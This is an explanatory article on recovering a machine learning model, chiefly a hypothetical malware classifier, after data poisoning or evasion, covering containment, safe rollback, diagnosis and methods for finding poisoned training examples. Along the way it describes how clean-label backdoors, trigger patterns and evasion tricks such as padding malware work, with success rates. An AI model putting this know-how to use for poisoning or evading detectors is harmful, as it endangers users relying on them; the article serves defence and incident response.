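# Recovering a machine learning model after poisoning or evasion

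## What poisoning and evasion leave behind, and what recovery has to restore

A machine learning model is a program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Mail services use such models to filter spam, and security companies use them to detect malicious software. An attacker can make a model give wrong results in two main ways. In poisoning, the attacker alters the training data, or the model itself during training, so that the model learns what the attacker wants. In evasion, the attacker alters an input at the time of use, without changing the model, so that the model gets it wrong. Recovery means returning the model to service after an attack by finding the fault, repairing or replacing the model, and testing the result.

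Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) set out the usual vocabulary for these attacks in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks and defences written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They note that the common learning algorithms lack the kind of security proofs that cryptography has, and that engineers adopt most defences because these appear to work in practice. Apostol Vassilev concluded in Nextgov's *NIST releases finalized guidelines on protecting AI from attacks* (2025) that some risk remains whatever an organisation does, so it should "prepare a plan for recovery from a breach".

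### How a classifier learns, and where an attacker can reach it

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into classes, such as harmless and malicious. To train one, a developer collects $n$ examples, each an input $x_i$ with its label $y_i$. A training algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers, its weights $\theta$, to make the average error on those examples small:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

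Here $f_\theta(x_i)$ is the model's prediction, and the loss $\ell$ measures how far that prediction is from the label. The developer tests the trained model on examples not used in training, then deploys it on new, unlabeled inputs.

An attacker can exploit almost every symbol in the formula. One who can add or change the pairs $(x_i, y_i)$ can poison the data, and one who can write to $\theta$ can poison the model directly. An attacker who can do neither may still be able to attempt evasion by choosing the input $x$ to the deployed model. Under data poisoning, the training algorithm still works correctly, and the model learns from the poisoned pairs in the same way as from the rest of the data. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) points out that a victim who keeps control of training minimises the same loss as anyone training a benign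 classifier.

In a hypothetical case, a security company trains a malware classifier on 50,000 program files, half of them harmless and half malicious. An attacker supplied 500 of the harmless files, which make up 1% of the training set and 2% of the harmless class. All 500 are working programs that really are harmless, but they share an unusual combination of file properties. The classifier learns to treat this combination as a sign that a file is harmless. Some months later, the attacker releases malware with the same combination.

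The route is realistic. *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (Severi, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) describes how security companies buy labelled files from threat-intelligence platforms, to which anyone can submit a program. Pools of antivirus engines label the files. The companies need tens to hundreds of millions of files, far too many for specialists to screen closely.

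Severi and colleagues tested a classifier built from decision trees on EMBER, a public collection with 600,000 labelled Windows files for training. With 6,000 poisoned files (1% of the training set) and a pattern covering 8 of the 2,351 features that describe each file, accuracy on malware carrying the pattern fell from 100% to below 3% on average. Accuracy on ordinary files changed by less than 0.1%. This attacker could set any feature at will, which real attackers cannot do. When the researchers allowed changes only to the 17 features that their tool could alter in arbitrary Windows programs, the attacker needed about 2% poison for a comparable effect. When the attacker also had no access to the target model, the classifier still caught roughly 55% of the marked malware, but missing the rest would be a serious failure for a security product.

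### The attacks by name

Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks first by what the attacker wants to damage. Privacy attacks extract secrets from a model but leave it working as before, so they fall outside recovery as used here. The rest target either availability (making the model useless to everyone) or integrity (making it wrong where that suits the attacker).

Availability poisoning degrades the model on all inputs. In a 2008 attack on spam filters, researchers planted spam containing long runs of words from legitimate mail, which caused the filter to flag legitimate mail. The crude version is to flip labels, which may require poisoning a large share of the examples. Routine monitoring usually catches availability poisoning because accuracy drops for everyone.

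Targeted poisoning changes the model's prediction on a few inputs that the attacker picked in advance, such as one particular ransomware file. The model behaves normally on all other inputs, so a defender has very little to notice.

Backdoor poisoning teaches the model a rule that takes effect only when the input contains a chosen signal, the trigger. The first published example, BadNets in 2017, added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels to a target class. The model then assigned any image with the patch to that class. Backdoor poisoning is the only attack in NIST's scheme that requires control of both the training data and later inputs.

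In clean-label poisoning, the attacker can change training examples but somebody else assigns the labels, as the antivirus engines do in the malware case. This is a restriction on the attacker rather than a separate goal, and the taxonomy lists it under both availability and integrity. Clean-label attacks typically need more poison, and the examples they leave behind have correct labels, so a defender who rechecks the labels finds nothing wrong. The 500 files in the running example are clean-label backdoor poison.

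An attacker can also poison the weights directly, which the taxonomy calls model poisoning. This happens mostly in federated learning and in the supply chain. In federated learning, many participants train on their own data and send weight updates to a central server, and a malicious participant can send a harmful update. In the supply chain, a supplier delivers a model, or a component of one, that already contains the fault. Victims of model poisoning won't find the cause by searching their own training data, because the fault didn't come from that data.

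Evasion happens after training. The attacker makes an adversarial example, an input changed, usually slightly, so that the model misjudges it. An attacker with full knowledge of the model can calculate which small change pushes the prediction furthest in the wrong direction. An attacker without that knowledge can send trial inputs and observe the outputs. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Attackers can also build a substitute model, make adversarial examples that fool it, and use them against the real one. Real attackers often use simpler methods. In a study of a commercial phishing-page detector, described in the taxonomy, researchers examined 4,600 samples the system was uncertain about and found 100 adversarial examples, made by cropping, masking or blurring images.

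### Why the two faults need different repairs

From outside, the results can look identical: a malicious file passes as harmless. What the attacker leaves behind is quite different.

Poisoning leaves a deliberately introduced fault in the data, the weights, or both. The fault can in principle be removed, because there is a well-defined sound model to aim for, the one that the same algorithm would have produced from the other 49,500 files. If the company saved a copy of the model from before the poisoned files arrived, it already has a sound version.

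Vassilev and colleagues cite a result that, without further assumptions about the attack, a backdoor is indistinguishable from a feature that occurs naturally in the data. Many harmless programs share odd properties, for example because the same compiler produced them. A defender therefore has to assume something about how the poison behaves, such as that it creates the strongest feature in the data, and the repair depends on that assumption being correct.

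Evasion leaves no damage to undo, because the attacker changes neither the data nor the weights and exploits a weakness the model already had when it was released. Suppose the malware company had trained on 50,000 clean files and an attacker then found that padding malware with harmless code gets it through. Last month's version of the model would have the same weakness. A new model trained on the same files very probably would too, because adversarial examples occur across model designs and fields of application, and an example made against one model often works on another. One explanation that Vassilev and colleagues mention, for image classifiers, is that models rely on features that don't match human perception. If so, the weakness comes from ordinary training on ordinary data. "Recovery" is therefore a slightly loose term here, since the developer has to give the model a property it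 never had.

### What recovery has to achieve

Recovery must stop the attack from working, restore the model's performance on its ordinary task to what it was before the attack, and close the route the attacker used.

No finished NIST standard lists these three, but a draft comes close. Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, a preliminary version released for comment in December 2025, ask organisations to eradicate the root cause of a compromise, including poisoned training data. They also want organisations to check the restored model and data for residual poisoning, and to confirm that accuracy and the false alarm rate are at expected levels, before declaring normal operation. They expect the effort to vary widely: a simple case may only require restoring from backup, a harder one returning to an older version,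 and the worst retraining completely. Oddly, the passages on poisoned data are in the column for AI used in cyber defence, which covers systems such as malware classifiers. For AI systems in general, the corresponding entries on eradication and on checking restored assets refer the reader to standard cybersecurity practice, which offers little guidance on what a model has learned.

The few documented poisoning incidents show why recovery has to close the route the poison took. Vassilev and colleagues list three. Twitter users corrupted Tay, a Microsoft chatbot, within 24 hours of its release in 2016. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to try to mistrain Gmail's spam filter. Somebody also submitted many similar but not identical samples of one ransomware family to a virus-sharing platform so that the VirusTotal service would misclassify the family. In all three cases,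 the system kept learning from whatever outsiders sent it. A cleaned model that goes back to the same unguarded data source can pick up the same poison at its next update.

This aim has to be more modest for evasion. A malware scanner must examine files from strangers, so its owner cannot stop adversarial examples from reaching it, but can make them harder to produce.

### Three measures

Clean accuracy is the share of untampered inputs that the model gets right. Attack success rate is the share of attack inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. Robust accuracy is the share of inputs the model gets right after a specified attack of a specified strength has altered them, and it can't be interpreted unless both are reported.

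Backdoor researchers usually report clean accuracy (often called "benign accuracy") and attack success rate, according to *Wicked Oddities* (2024). Measuring them takes two test sets. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026), the experimenters left one set of test images untouched and stamped the trigger, a white three-by-three-pixel square, onto test images from outside the target class. Similarly, the malware company would add its own trigger to malicious files that the classifier has never seen and count how many pass as harmless.

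The figures below are invented. They follow the company's classifier through the backdoor attack and a successful removal of the poison.

| Measure | Before the attack | After the attack | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 98.0% | 97.9% | 97.8% |
| Attack success rate (malware with the trigger) | 2% | 97% | 3% |
| Robust accuracy (malware padded with a fixed amount of harmless code) | 30% | 30% | 30% |

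Clean accuracy barely changes from left to right, as a competent backdoor attacker intends. Experiments on images show the same pattern. In *Poisoning-based Backdoor Attacks for Arbitrary Target Label with Positive Triggers* (2024), attack success rose as the share of poison increased from 1% to 10%, while clean accuracy dropped negligibly. A company that looks only at the top row would miss the attack and could not tell whether its repair had worked. Availability poisoning is the exception, because the damage it does is the drop in clean accuracy. For a malware scanner, the company should count false alarms separately, since customers notice quickly when a product blocks their legitimate programs.

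The attack success rate starts at 2% because even the unpoisoned classifier misses some malware, with or without the trigger. Repair should therefore aim to return the rate to that baseline rather than to zero.

The bottom row does not change. Removing the 500 files eliminated the backdoor, but padding still evades the classifier, as it did before the poisoning.

Poisoning and evasion therefore have different main remedies. After poisoning, the developer can retrain on cleansed data by removing or relabelling the suspected poison and training a new model from fresh weights. After evasion, the developer can use adversarial retraining, which means training the model again on adversarial examples with their correct labels. Vassilev and colleagues count the underlying technique among the few defences against evasion that have held up, but it takes a lot of computation because the developer has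 to keep generating new adversarial examples as training proceeds. For the malware company, adversarial retraining would raise the figures in the bottom row of the table, but it usually lowers those in the top row somewhat.

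## Containing the incident and establishing which attack it was

The malware company cannot choose between cleansing its data and adversarial retraining until it knows which attack it suffered. At first it may have only a complaint from a customer whose computer ran ransomware that the classifier had labelled harmless. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, points out that data poisoning need not involve malware, a stolen credential or a network intrusion, so the company's other alarms may well not have gone off. The company therefore has to limit the damage before it understands the cause, without destroying evidence it will need later.

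### The first steps

The company first takes the affected function out of service, though not necessarily the whole product. If malicious files are passing as harmless, it can stop releasing files on the classifier's verdict alone but keep blocking those the classifier flags. In *Attacks against machine learning*, an account of defending Google's services, Bursztein (2018) recommends having controls ready in advance to delay or halt processing while engineers debug a classifier. Somebody also needs the authority to use these controls. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), an industry guide, includes a sample division of duties in which the incident commander is accountable for taking a model offline, and the machine learning engineers do it and consult the lawyers.

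The Coalition wants responders to make forensic copies, including of the model's weights, before containing the incident. This matters most for a chatbot that remembers past conversations, because containment can mean wiping that memory. Switching off a classifier with fixed weights destroys nothing, so the malware company can do that at once and make copies afterwards. If a model updates itself continuously, its owner should pause the updates and copy the weights before changing anything else.

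Automatic retraining has to stop too, since the next scheduled run would train a new version on the same poisoned data. Retraining can do harm even after an evasion attack. If the company retrains on files the classifier judged harmless, the attacker's malware enters the training set labelled as harmless, and the evasion attack becomes a poisoning attack. *AI Data Security* (2025), published by the US National Security Agency and five partners, including the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA, advises organisations to abort a training run if the training database fails its certificate check, and then to audit the whole database.

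The company then preserves the training data, the logs, the offending inputs and their outputs, and every checkpoint (a copy of the weights saved at one point in time). It needs the exact data that the training program read, because an attacker can break into a server after the owner has screened the data but before training starts, as Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022) point out in *Poison Forensics*. An archived copy of the screened data would then look clean. For models that generate text, responders also need the raw outputs. Microsoft notes in its advice on AI incidents that the same prompt may produce harmful text today and something different tomorrow, so replaying it later may not recreate what the customer saw.

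Finally, operators need a substitute for the classifier in the meantime, such as an older version, hand-written rules, human review, or a different model. This is easier for those who already combine several methods. Gmail's spam defence, as Bursztein described it, included a reputation system, a large linear classifier and a deep learning classifier, so losing one would not have left the mail unfiltered. A substitute model is a poor choice if it was trained on the same poisoned feed.

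### When an older version is safe

Rollback, putting an earlier saved version back into service, is the quickest repair for poisoning. It is safe only if the company collected that version's training data before the first poison arrived. If $t_v$ is the time at which the company collected the data for version $v$, and $t_p$ is the time at which the first poisoned example entered the collection, the condition is

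$$t_v < t_p$$

The condition must also hold for every earlier version that supplied starting weights for $v$, because a model that continues training from poisoned weights can inherit the fault.

The date of the attack is a bad guide to $t_p$. For example, the attacker's first marked files might reach the company on 10 March, but the marked malware might not appear until September.

| Version | Data collected | Released | Safe to restore? |
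|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 5 January | February | Yes |
| 13 | 1 April | May | No |
| 14 | 1 July | August | No |

An engineer who dated the incident from the first customer complaint would restore version 14, which came out before September and has the backdoor.

To find $t_p$, the company needs a reliable record of when each file arrived. NSA and its partners recommend a signed, append-only ledger of changes to the data, so that nobody can alter an entry unnoticed. They also recommend storing any permanently modified item as a new entry and documenting the changes. Some public image collections are only lists of web addresses, so the relevant date is when the company downloaded each picture, which may be years after somebody compiled the list. In the meantime, anyone who buys an expired domain on the list can replace the pictures behind it. NSA and its partners say an effective attack of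 this kind can cost as little as $60.

The earliest poison that investigators have found shows only that the poisoning began no later than that date. Replaying the attack on an older version of the model is a useful check, but passing it doesn't prove that the version's data is clean. Shan and colleagues note that current poisoning attacks need a critical mass of poisoned examples to work, so a version trained on the first 30 of the attacker's 500 files might behave normally. The company could perhaps use that version as a stopgap, but shouldn't resume training on its data, because those 30 files would count towards the next attempt.

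Even if rolling back to version 12 is safe, that version was not trained on malware that appeared after January. If the attack was evasion, an older version probably has the same weakness, so rolling back would lose the newer training without removing the weakness.

### Replaying the input

The company can distinguish the possible causes by testing the misclassified file on other models, and older versions are the easiest to try. If every version up to 12 classifies the file as malicious and every version from 13 onwards classifies it as harmless, something introduced between January and April is suspect. This doesn't prove poisoning, because the company may have changed the training code or bought a large batch of clean data in the same months.

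A better comparison is to train several new copies of the model on all the data and several more without the suspect source, changing nothing else except the random choices in training. The invented figures below show how many copies in each group of ten classify the malicious file as harmless.

| Training data for the ten copies | Poisoning | Evasion | Ordinary error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 10 | 7 | 4 |
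| Everything except the suspect source | 0 | 7 | 5 |

The difference between the rows indicates which attack it was. Under evasion, many copies make the mistake whether or not the source is removed. A gap as small as that between 4 and 5 is noise. In a single replay, an adversarial example closely fitted to one model may fail to fool another by chance, which would look like evidence of poisoning. Training ten copies in each group guards against this error.

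The test works only if the company removes enough of the right data. An attacker can upload the files through many accounts, and several vendors may resell files from the same sharing platform, so dropping a single vendor may change little. Grouping files by where they originated makes more sense. If the company started from a component someone else trained, it should also swap that component, because it may have already been poisoned when the company got it.

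Engineers test separately for a trigger by copying the unusual combination of properties from the offending file into a few hundred other malicious programs from unrelated families. If the model now classifies most of them as harmless, that combination is causing errors across many inputs, which is how a backdoor behaves.

Evasion can also behave this way. Bursztein describes a spammer who noticed that when an email contained the same attachment part several times, Gmail displayed only the last one, so he added an invisible first part filled with reputable web domains. This trick could be attached to almost any spam without any poisoning. A negative result is also inconclusive, because targeted poisoning has no general trigger. The trigger test is most useful together with the retraining comparison. If a signal works on models trained with the suspect source but not on models trained without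 it, that points strongly to a backdoor.

NSA and its partners offer a simpler rule for telling an attack from data drift, the gradual change in real-world inputs that makes any model less accurate over time. They say slow decline suggests drift, while abrupt, dramatic change suggests an attacker. The rule suits availability poisoning, but it would miss the backdoor in the malware classifier, which barely changes overall accuracy. Poisoning that is added slowly could also look like drift.

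### How "Poison Forensics" separates the cases

Training new copies of a large model takes a lot of computation, so Shan and colleagues approximate the comparison with machine unlearning. This changes a trained model to behave as if chosen examples had never been in its training data. They mainly use it to trace an attack back to the poisoned examples, but they also use one round of it to establish whether the training data was poisoned at all.

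The system needs the model, its training data, and the exact input and wrong output. It divides the training data into two clusters according to how the examples affect the model's weights, makes the model unlearn each cluster separately, and checks whether the mistake remains. In a poisoning case, the model can unlearn a cluster of innocent data and still make the mistake, because the poison is elsewhere, so the system discards that cluster and continues searching the rest. Evasion and ordinary errors are more sensitive to changes across the model, so unlearning any large part of the data should change the result. If the result changes whichever cluster the model unlearns, the system can discard neither and concludes that poisoning was not the cause.

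Shan and colleagues tested this with four evasion methods on five datasets. Two of the methods require access to the model's internals, and the other two use only its outputs. They used 100 attack inputs for each combination of method and task, plus 100 ordinary mistakes per task. The system never classified any of these as poisoning.

That is a strong result for the attacks they tried, but the reasoning behind it is an intuition rather than a guarantee, and the fact that adversarial examples often transfer between models casts some doubt on it. An input that barely crosses the boundary between two classes will probably be classified differently when the model changes. Malware with a lot of harmless padding may lie far past the boundary and keep its classification, so the system could mistake it for poison. The four methods in the test search for small, calculated changes, so the result is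 little evidence about cruder evasion. Shan and colleagues also exclude attackers who tamper directly with the weights or the training process.

The researchers acknowledge another weakness, a "false flag" attack, in which the attacker crafts an error that leads the system to blame an innocent data provider. Doing this while the model is in use would require access to the training data and a harder calculation than ordinary evasion. They still want a person to confirm the finding before anyone makes a lasting decision, and they think blame can be assigned only where an effective tool records the origin of the data.

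### The price of a wrong diagnosis

If the malware-detection company mistakes evasion for poisoning, it throws away good training files, pays for retraining, and may end its contract with an honest supplier. Padded malware gets through at the same rate as before. There was never a backdoor, so a test for one will come back clean, and the company may not notice the problem for some time.

Mistaking poisoning for evasion is probably worse. The company would retrain on correctly labeled samples of altered malware but leave the attacker's 500 files in the training set. If the new samples happen to include the trigger, the classifier may learn to ignore it, and the fix would appear to have worked. But any other trigger the attacker had planted would still work, and the attacker could still get into the data the same way. The company would also lose some clean accuracy to a remedy meant for evasion.

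Mistaking an ordinary error for an attack does less harm than the reverse, mainly causing downtime and taking up staff hours. But it may happen more often, since every classifier makes errors even when nobody is attacking it.

### Tay, Gmail and VirusTotal

There are few public records of real poisoning attacks. MITRE, a US non-profit, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. The early ATLAS *Case Studies Page* lists eleven cases, and only Tay and VirusTotal have "poisoning" in their titles.

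Microsoft deactivated Tay within 24 hours of its launch in March 2016, according to BBC's *Tay*. By then Tay had posted more than 96,000 tweets, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*. Microsoft apologised in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016) and said it would keep Tay offline until the company was confident it could better anticipate malicious intent.

It isn't clear how much of the Tay incident was poisoning. Neowin's *Microsoft* reports that users could tell Tay to repeat what they had written, and that this produced some of the worst tweets. A bot that repeats an insult on command hasn't learned from it, so the repair is to remove the command. eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* describes Tay first parroting users and later generating offensive posts of its own, which would fit poisoning better. The containment is well documented, but Microsoft has published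 little about what it did to the model or the data afterwards, so the incident provides no evidence on whether a repair would have worked.

Bursztein reports that some of the most advanced spam groups tried to mislead Gmail's filter by regularly marking huge amounts of spam as "not spam". He counts at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues had already shown in 2008 that an attacker who controlled only 1% of the training messages could make the SpamBayes filter useless.

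Bursztein does not say whether any of the four attempts succeeded, or whether Google had to roll back or retrain. His advice suggests what Google considered important. He recommends limiting how many examples one user can contribute, or giving less weight to each further report from the same user. He also recommends running the new classifier alongside the old one on the same traffic before release to see how much has changed. This comparison also helps with containment because an operator who keeps the previous version running has it ready to restore.

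In the VirusTotal case, investigators noticed unusual data before anyone reported a faulty model. AVID (2023), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, reproduces the ATLAS account. Researchers at the security company McAfee saw an unusual rise in reports of one ransomware family and found that many of the samples had arrived within a short time. The samples all had equivalent text strings and the same compile time, and their code was between 74% and 98% similar. Somebody had used "metame", a tool that rewrites a program's code, to produce variants of one original file. Some variants would not run but were still classified as that ransomware family.

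Those clues would have made the poisoned samples fairly easy to remove, because a shared compile time is simple to search for. AVID's entry does not record whether anyone removed them, which models had learned from them, or whether any operator retrained. PromptRiskDB, which compiles ATLAS data, dates the incident to 2020. Researchers are still studying the underlying weakness. Lan, Demetrio and colleagues show how an attacker can plant tiny malicious patterns in harmless programs so that antivirus engines label the programs as malware. These false labels then poison classifiers trained on them. An investigator who rechecks such a program with the same engines will get the same wrong label.

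In a more recent case, it is unclear whether a criminal carried out the attack or researchers demonstrated it. Trend Micro, a security company, submitted the case to ATLAS in 2025 and describes it as based on a real-world poisoning attack on a model hosted in the cloud. But the company also presents it as a discovery by its own researchers, who had found 1,453 AI models in container registries, the online stores from which organisations fetch packaged software.

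### What official guidance covers

The government advice and the industry framework do not fit together well. The NSA and its partners concentrate on protecting data before an attack. Their ledger and signature checks would make it much easier to find out when data was first poisoned, but they mention incident response planning only in a table and give no steps for containment or rollback.

The Coalition for Secure AI covers those steps in more detail, including rollback to secure versions, alternative systems, and a gradual return to service with closer monitoring. However, its response plan covers only language models, systems that look up documents for them, and AI agents, so the malware company would have to adapt it. Its sample playbook for poisoned training data includes scanning the dataset for shifts and label anomalies and having a person review the scores, but not what to do once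 the reviewer confirms the poisoning. The Coalition's playbooks for poisoned chatbot memory do include quarantine and repair.

NIST's draft Cyber AI Profile of December 2025 comes closest to joining the two. It progresses from restoring a backup to complete retraining, but organisations still have to devise their own test for whether the backup is old enough. The Coalition lists "data poisoning evaluation" among the tasks of forensic analysis without describing how to do one, so the company has to work out for itself which of its 50,000 files are poisoned.

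## Finding the poisoned training examples

The malware company can search its 50,000 files by screening or by traceback. In screening, it looks for files that differ from the others or make a model worse. This needs no evidence of an attack, so the company can do it before every training run. In traceback, it starts from an input the model got wrong, such as the ransomware that reached the customer, and looks for the training files responsible.

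Researchers judge a search for poisoned examples by its precision and recall. Precision is the share of removed examples that were poisoned, and recall is the share of all poisoned examples that were removed. If a company removes 1,000 files, including 400 of the 500 that an attacker poisoned, precision is 40% and recall is 80%. A search with low precision discards good training data. If recall is low, the remaining poison may keep the attack working after retraining.

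### Screening without evidence of an attack

The most direct screen is RONI, short for "reject on negative impact". Nelson, Barreno and colleagues proposed it for the spam filter they attacked in 2008. The defender trains a model on a small trusted set $T$ and measures its accuracy $A$ on separate labelled examples. Then the defender adds one candidate example $z$, trains again, and compares:

$$\Delta(z) = A(T \cup \{z\}) - A(T)$$

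The defender repeats this with several trusted sets to average out chance and rejects $z$ if accuracy drops by more than a chosen amount. The trusted sets have to be small because one message among 50,000 would barely change the result.

RONI suits availability poisoning, where each poisoned message does visible harm. It is nearly useless against a backdoor because the labelled test examples don't contain the trigger, so accuracy on them hardly changes. Even the 6,000 poisoned files in the experiment by Severi and colleagues barely changed ordinary accuracy, so one file alone would have no detectable effect. RONI is also slow, since checking 50,000 files with five trusted sets takes 250,000 training runs, though each is small.

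Two newer screens use the trained model's representation of each example. A neural network processes an input in layers, and the last hidden layer, just before the output, reduces the input to a list of numbers called activations. *Δ-Influence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes and tests both screens.

In activation clustering, the defender trains a model on all the data, including the poison, and records the model's activations for every example in one class. An algorithm then sorts the examples into two groups by the similarity of their activations. If the class splits cleanly, the defender treats the smaller group as poison and removes it. The defender repeats this for the other classes. A poisoned example might be a photograph of a dog with a patch on it and the label "cat". The method assumes that the model classifies this photograph as a cat for a different reason than it does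 a real cat, and that the activations reflect the difference.

Spectral signatures give each example a score instead. Let $R(x_i)$ be the activations of example $i$ and $\bar{R}$ the average for its class. The defender finds the direction $v$ along which the activations in that class vary most (the top singular vector of the centred activations) and computes

$$\tau_i = \big((R(x_i) - \bar{R}) \cdot v\big)^2$$

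If the poisoned examples form a group far from the rest, the gap between the groups accounts for much of the variation in the class. The direction $v$ then points along the gap, and the poisoned examples get the highest scores. The defender removes the highest-scoring examples but has to guess how many. Tran, Li and Madry, who introduced the method in 2018, remove 1.5 times the maximum number of poisoned examples they expect. If the company correctly expects at most 500 poisoned files among its 25,000 harmless ones, it removes 750, so even a perfect ranking would give a precision of only 67%.

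Published results for these screens vary enormously. Shan and colleagues tested spectral signatures against BadNets, the patch attack, on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 50,000 small training images in ten classes. They reported 95.3% precision and 92.4% recall. Li and colleagues used the same attack and dataset and got similar recall, 88.3%, but only 3.6% precision. At those rates, the screen removes roughly 12,000 images to catch about 440 poisoned ones. They also tested activation clustering, and its precision ranged from 0.3% to 2.2% across three attacks and two datasets, probably because an algorithm set to produce two clusters will split a clean class too.

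The two teams used different models and settings, but part of the gap comes from how much of the data they poisoned. Shan and colleagues poisoned 10% of the images, while Li and colleagues poisoned 1%. Suppose a screen catches 90% of the poison and wrongly flags 5% of the clean examples. Among 50,000 images with 10% poison, it flags 4,500 poisoned and 2,250 clean ones, for a precision of 67%. With 1% poison, it flags 450 poisoned and 2,475 clean ones, and precision drops to 15%. Real attackers have good reason to use as little poison as they can, so precision measured at 10% probably overstates how precise a screen would be against them.

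### Influence functions

The obvious way to trace a mistake is to ask how much each training example contributed to it. Influence functions estimate this without retraining the model once for every example. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, give the formula for the effect of removing training example $z_i$ on the loss for a test input $z$:

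$$I(z_i, z) \approx \frac{1}{n}\, \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(z)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(z_i)$$

The gradient $\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}$ describes how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. The matrix of second derivatives, $H$, describes how the loss curves around the trained weights. To investigate a mistake, the defender sets the label in $z$ to the model's wrong answer. A large positive value then means that the model would be less confident in that label without $z_i$, so $z_i$ may be poisoned.

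The derivation of influence functions assumes a loss function with a single lowest point, which neural networks don't have. Shan and colleagues tested influence functions against the BadNets attack on CIFAR-10 and got less than 69% precision and recall. On ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million photographs, they stopped the calculation after 15 days on four graphics processors.

They blame the poor accuracy partly on judging examples one at a time. If the defender removes one of the attacker's 500 files, the model still learns the same rule from the other 499, so the estimated influence of each file is small and hard to measure. Testing every combination of files is infeasible because the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of files.

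### Clustering and pruning

"Poison Forensics" avoids both problems by testing whole groups of training examples. It repeats the earlier round of clustering and unlearning until only the poison is left. Each group needs only a yes-or-no answer, which is much easier to get than an exact contribution. In the steps below, $x_a$ is the attack input, $y_a$ is the wrong label, $f$ is the compromised model, and $f^-$ is a copy that has unlearned one group. The search runs as follows.

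1. For every training example, compute how the weights would move if the model had to give all classes equal probability on that example. This approximates the effect of forgetting it.
2. Sort the examples into two clusters according to these movements.
3. Make a copy of the model unlearn one cluster. Further training pushes the copy towards equal probabilities on that cluster while it keeps the original labels on everything else.
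4. Give the copy the attack input. The cluster counts as innocent if the copy is at least as confident in the wrong answer as the original was:

$$\ell\big(f^-(x_a), y_a\big) \le \ell\big(f(x_a), y_a\big)$$

5. Set the innocent cluster aside, split the remaining examples again, and continue until no further cluster can go. Whatever remains is the suspected poison.

Unlearning innocent data usually makes the model more confident in the wrong answer, because poison then makes up a larger share of the remaining data. In a BadNets attack on CIFAR-10, the loss for the wrong label averaged 0.09 in the original model. It fell to 0.02 when the model unlearned an innocent cluster and rose to 6.91 when it unlearned the poisoned one, a gap wide enough that the exact threshold for separating them hardly matters.

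Shan and colleagues ran six kinds of attack on images and malware, with 1,000 misclassified inputs for each combination of attack and dataset. Their method's lowest average precision was 98.4% and its lowest average recall was 96.8%, both for a clean-label attack on CIFAR-10. The table compares the method with spectral signatures on the backdoor attacks. Each cell gives precision, then recall.

| Attack | Spectral signatures | Poison Forensics |
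|---|---|---|
| Patch on CIFAR-10 images | 95.3% / 92.4% | 99.5% / 98.9% |
| Patch on ImageNet photographs | 96.0% / 93.7% | 99.1% / 99.1% |
| Optimised trigger on faces | 93.1% / 89.8% | 99.8% / 99.9% |
| Real glasses worn as a trigger | 43.2% / 67.4% | 99.5% / 97.1% |
| Clean-label backdoor in malware data | 2.1% / 15.1% | 99.2% / 98.2% |

The bottom row is closest to the malware company's case. That search took just under an hour for 600,000 files on one graphics processor. Clean-label poison takes longer to isolate because it is closer to ordinary data. One such attack on CIFAR-10 needed about eleven rounds of splitting, compared with three for the patch.

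The poison the search missed was mostly ineffective. In the glasses attack, leaving out the photographs the search missed lowered attack success by 0.08% on average, while leaving out the same number of randomly chosen poisoned photographs lowered it by 1.02%.

The method relies on gradients, so it needs a neural network. A company whose classifier consists of decision trees, like the one Severi and colleagues attacked, would have to train a neural network on the same files and hope that it learns the same backdoor.

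### Repairing influence estimates

Hammoudeh and Lowd kept the idea of scoring single examples and investigated why it fails. They found that common influence estimators favour training examples with a large loss. An example that the model already predicts confidently has a small gradient, so these estimators assign it little influence, even if it affected the model strongly earlier in training. The estimators can therefore miss backdoor poison, because a model can learn a conspicuous trigger so well that the poisoned examples end up with almost no loss.

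They demonstrated the problem with a classifier that separated frogs from a mixed class of aeroplanes and handwritten zeros. The training set held 10,000 ordinary images and 150 images of digits. When they asked which training images mattered most for a handwritten digit in the test set, the existing estimators consistently failed to rank the 150 digits highly.

Their remedy is to divide each gradient by its length, so that only its direction counts. In the version they found most effective, called GAS, the defender adds up the similarity between the two directions over checkpoints $t$ saved during training:

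$$\text{GAS}(z_i, z) \;\propto\; \sum_t \eta_t\, \frac{g_i^{(t)} \cdot g^{(t)}}{\lVert g_i^{(t)} \rVert\, \lVert g^{(t)} \rVert}$$

Here $g_i^{(t)}$ and $g^{(t)}$ are the gradients for the training example and the test input, and $\eta_t$ is the size of the training step. In the digits experiment, renormalising improved the estimators' rankings by up to 25 times on a standard measure. Hammoudeh and Lowd report that, against actual attacks, GAS often finds all of the poison without flagging any clean data.

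Defenders can also use GAS before anyone reports an attack. An attack input has an unusual number of very strong influences, whereas an ordinary input typically has many weak ones. The defender can therefore search recent inputs for this pattern and trace any that show it back to the training data.

Li and colleagues propose Δ-Influence, which finds poisoned training examples by tracking changes in each example's influence. The defender takes one attack input, gives it a random label, and blurs, rotates or recolours it. After each alteration, the defender recalculates the influence of every training example. The influence of poisoned examples drops nearly every time, because the alterations break the link between the trigger and the attacker's label. The influence of clean examples shows no consistent pattern. The defender therefore flags the examples whose influence falls sharply under nearly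 all the alterations.

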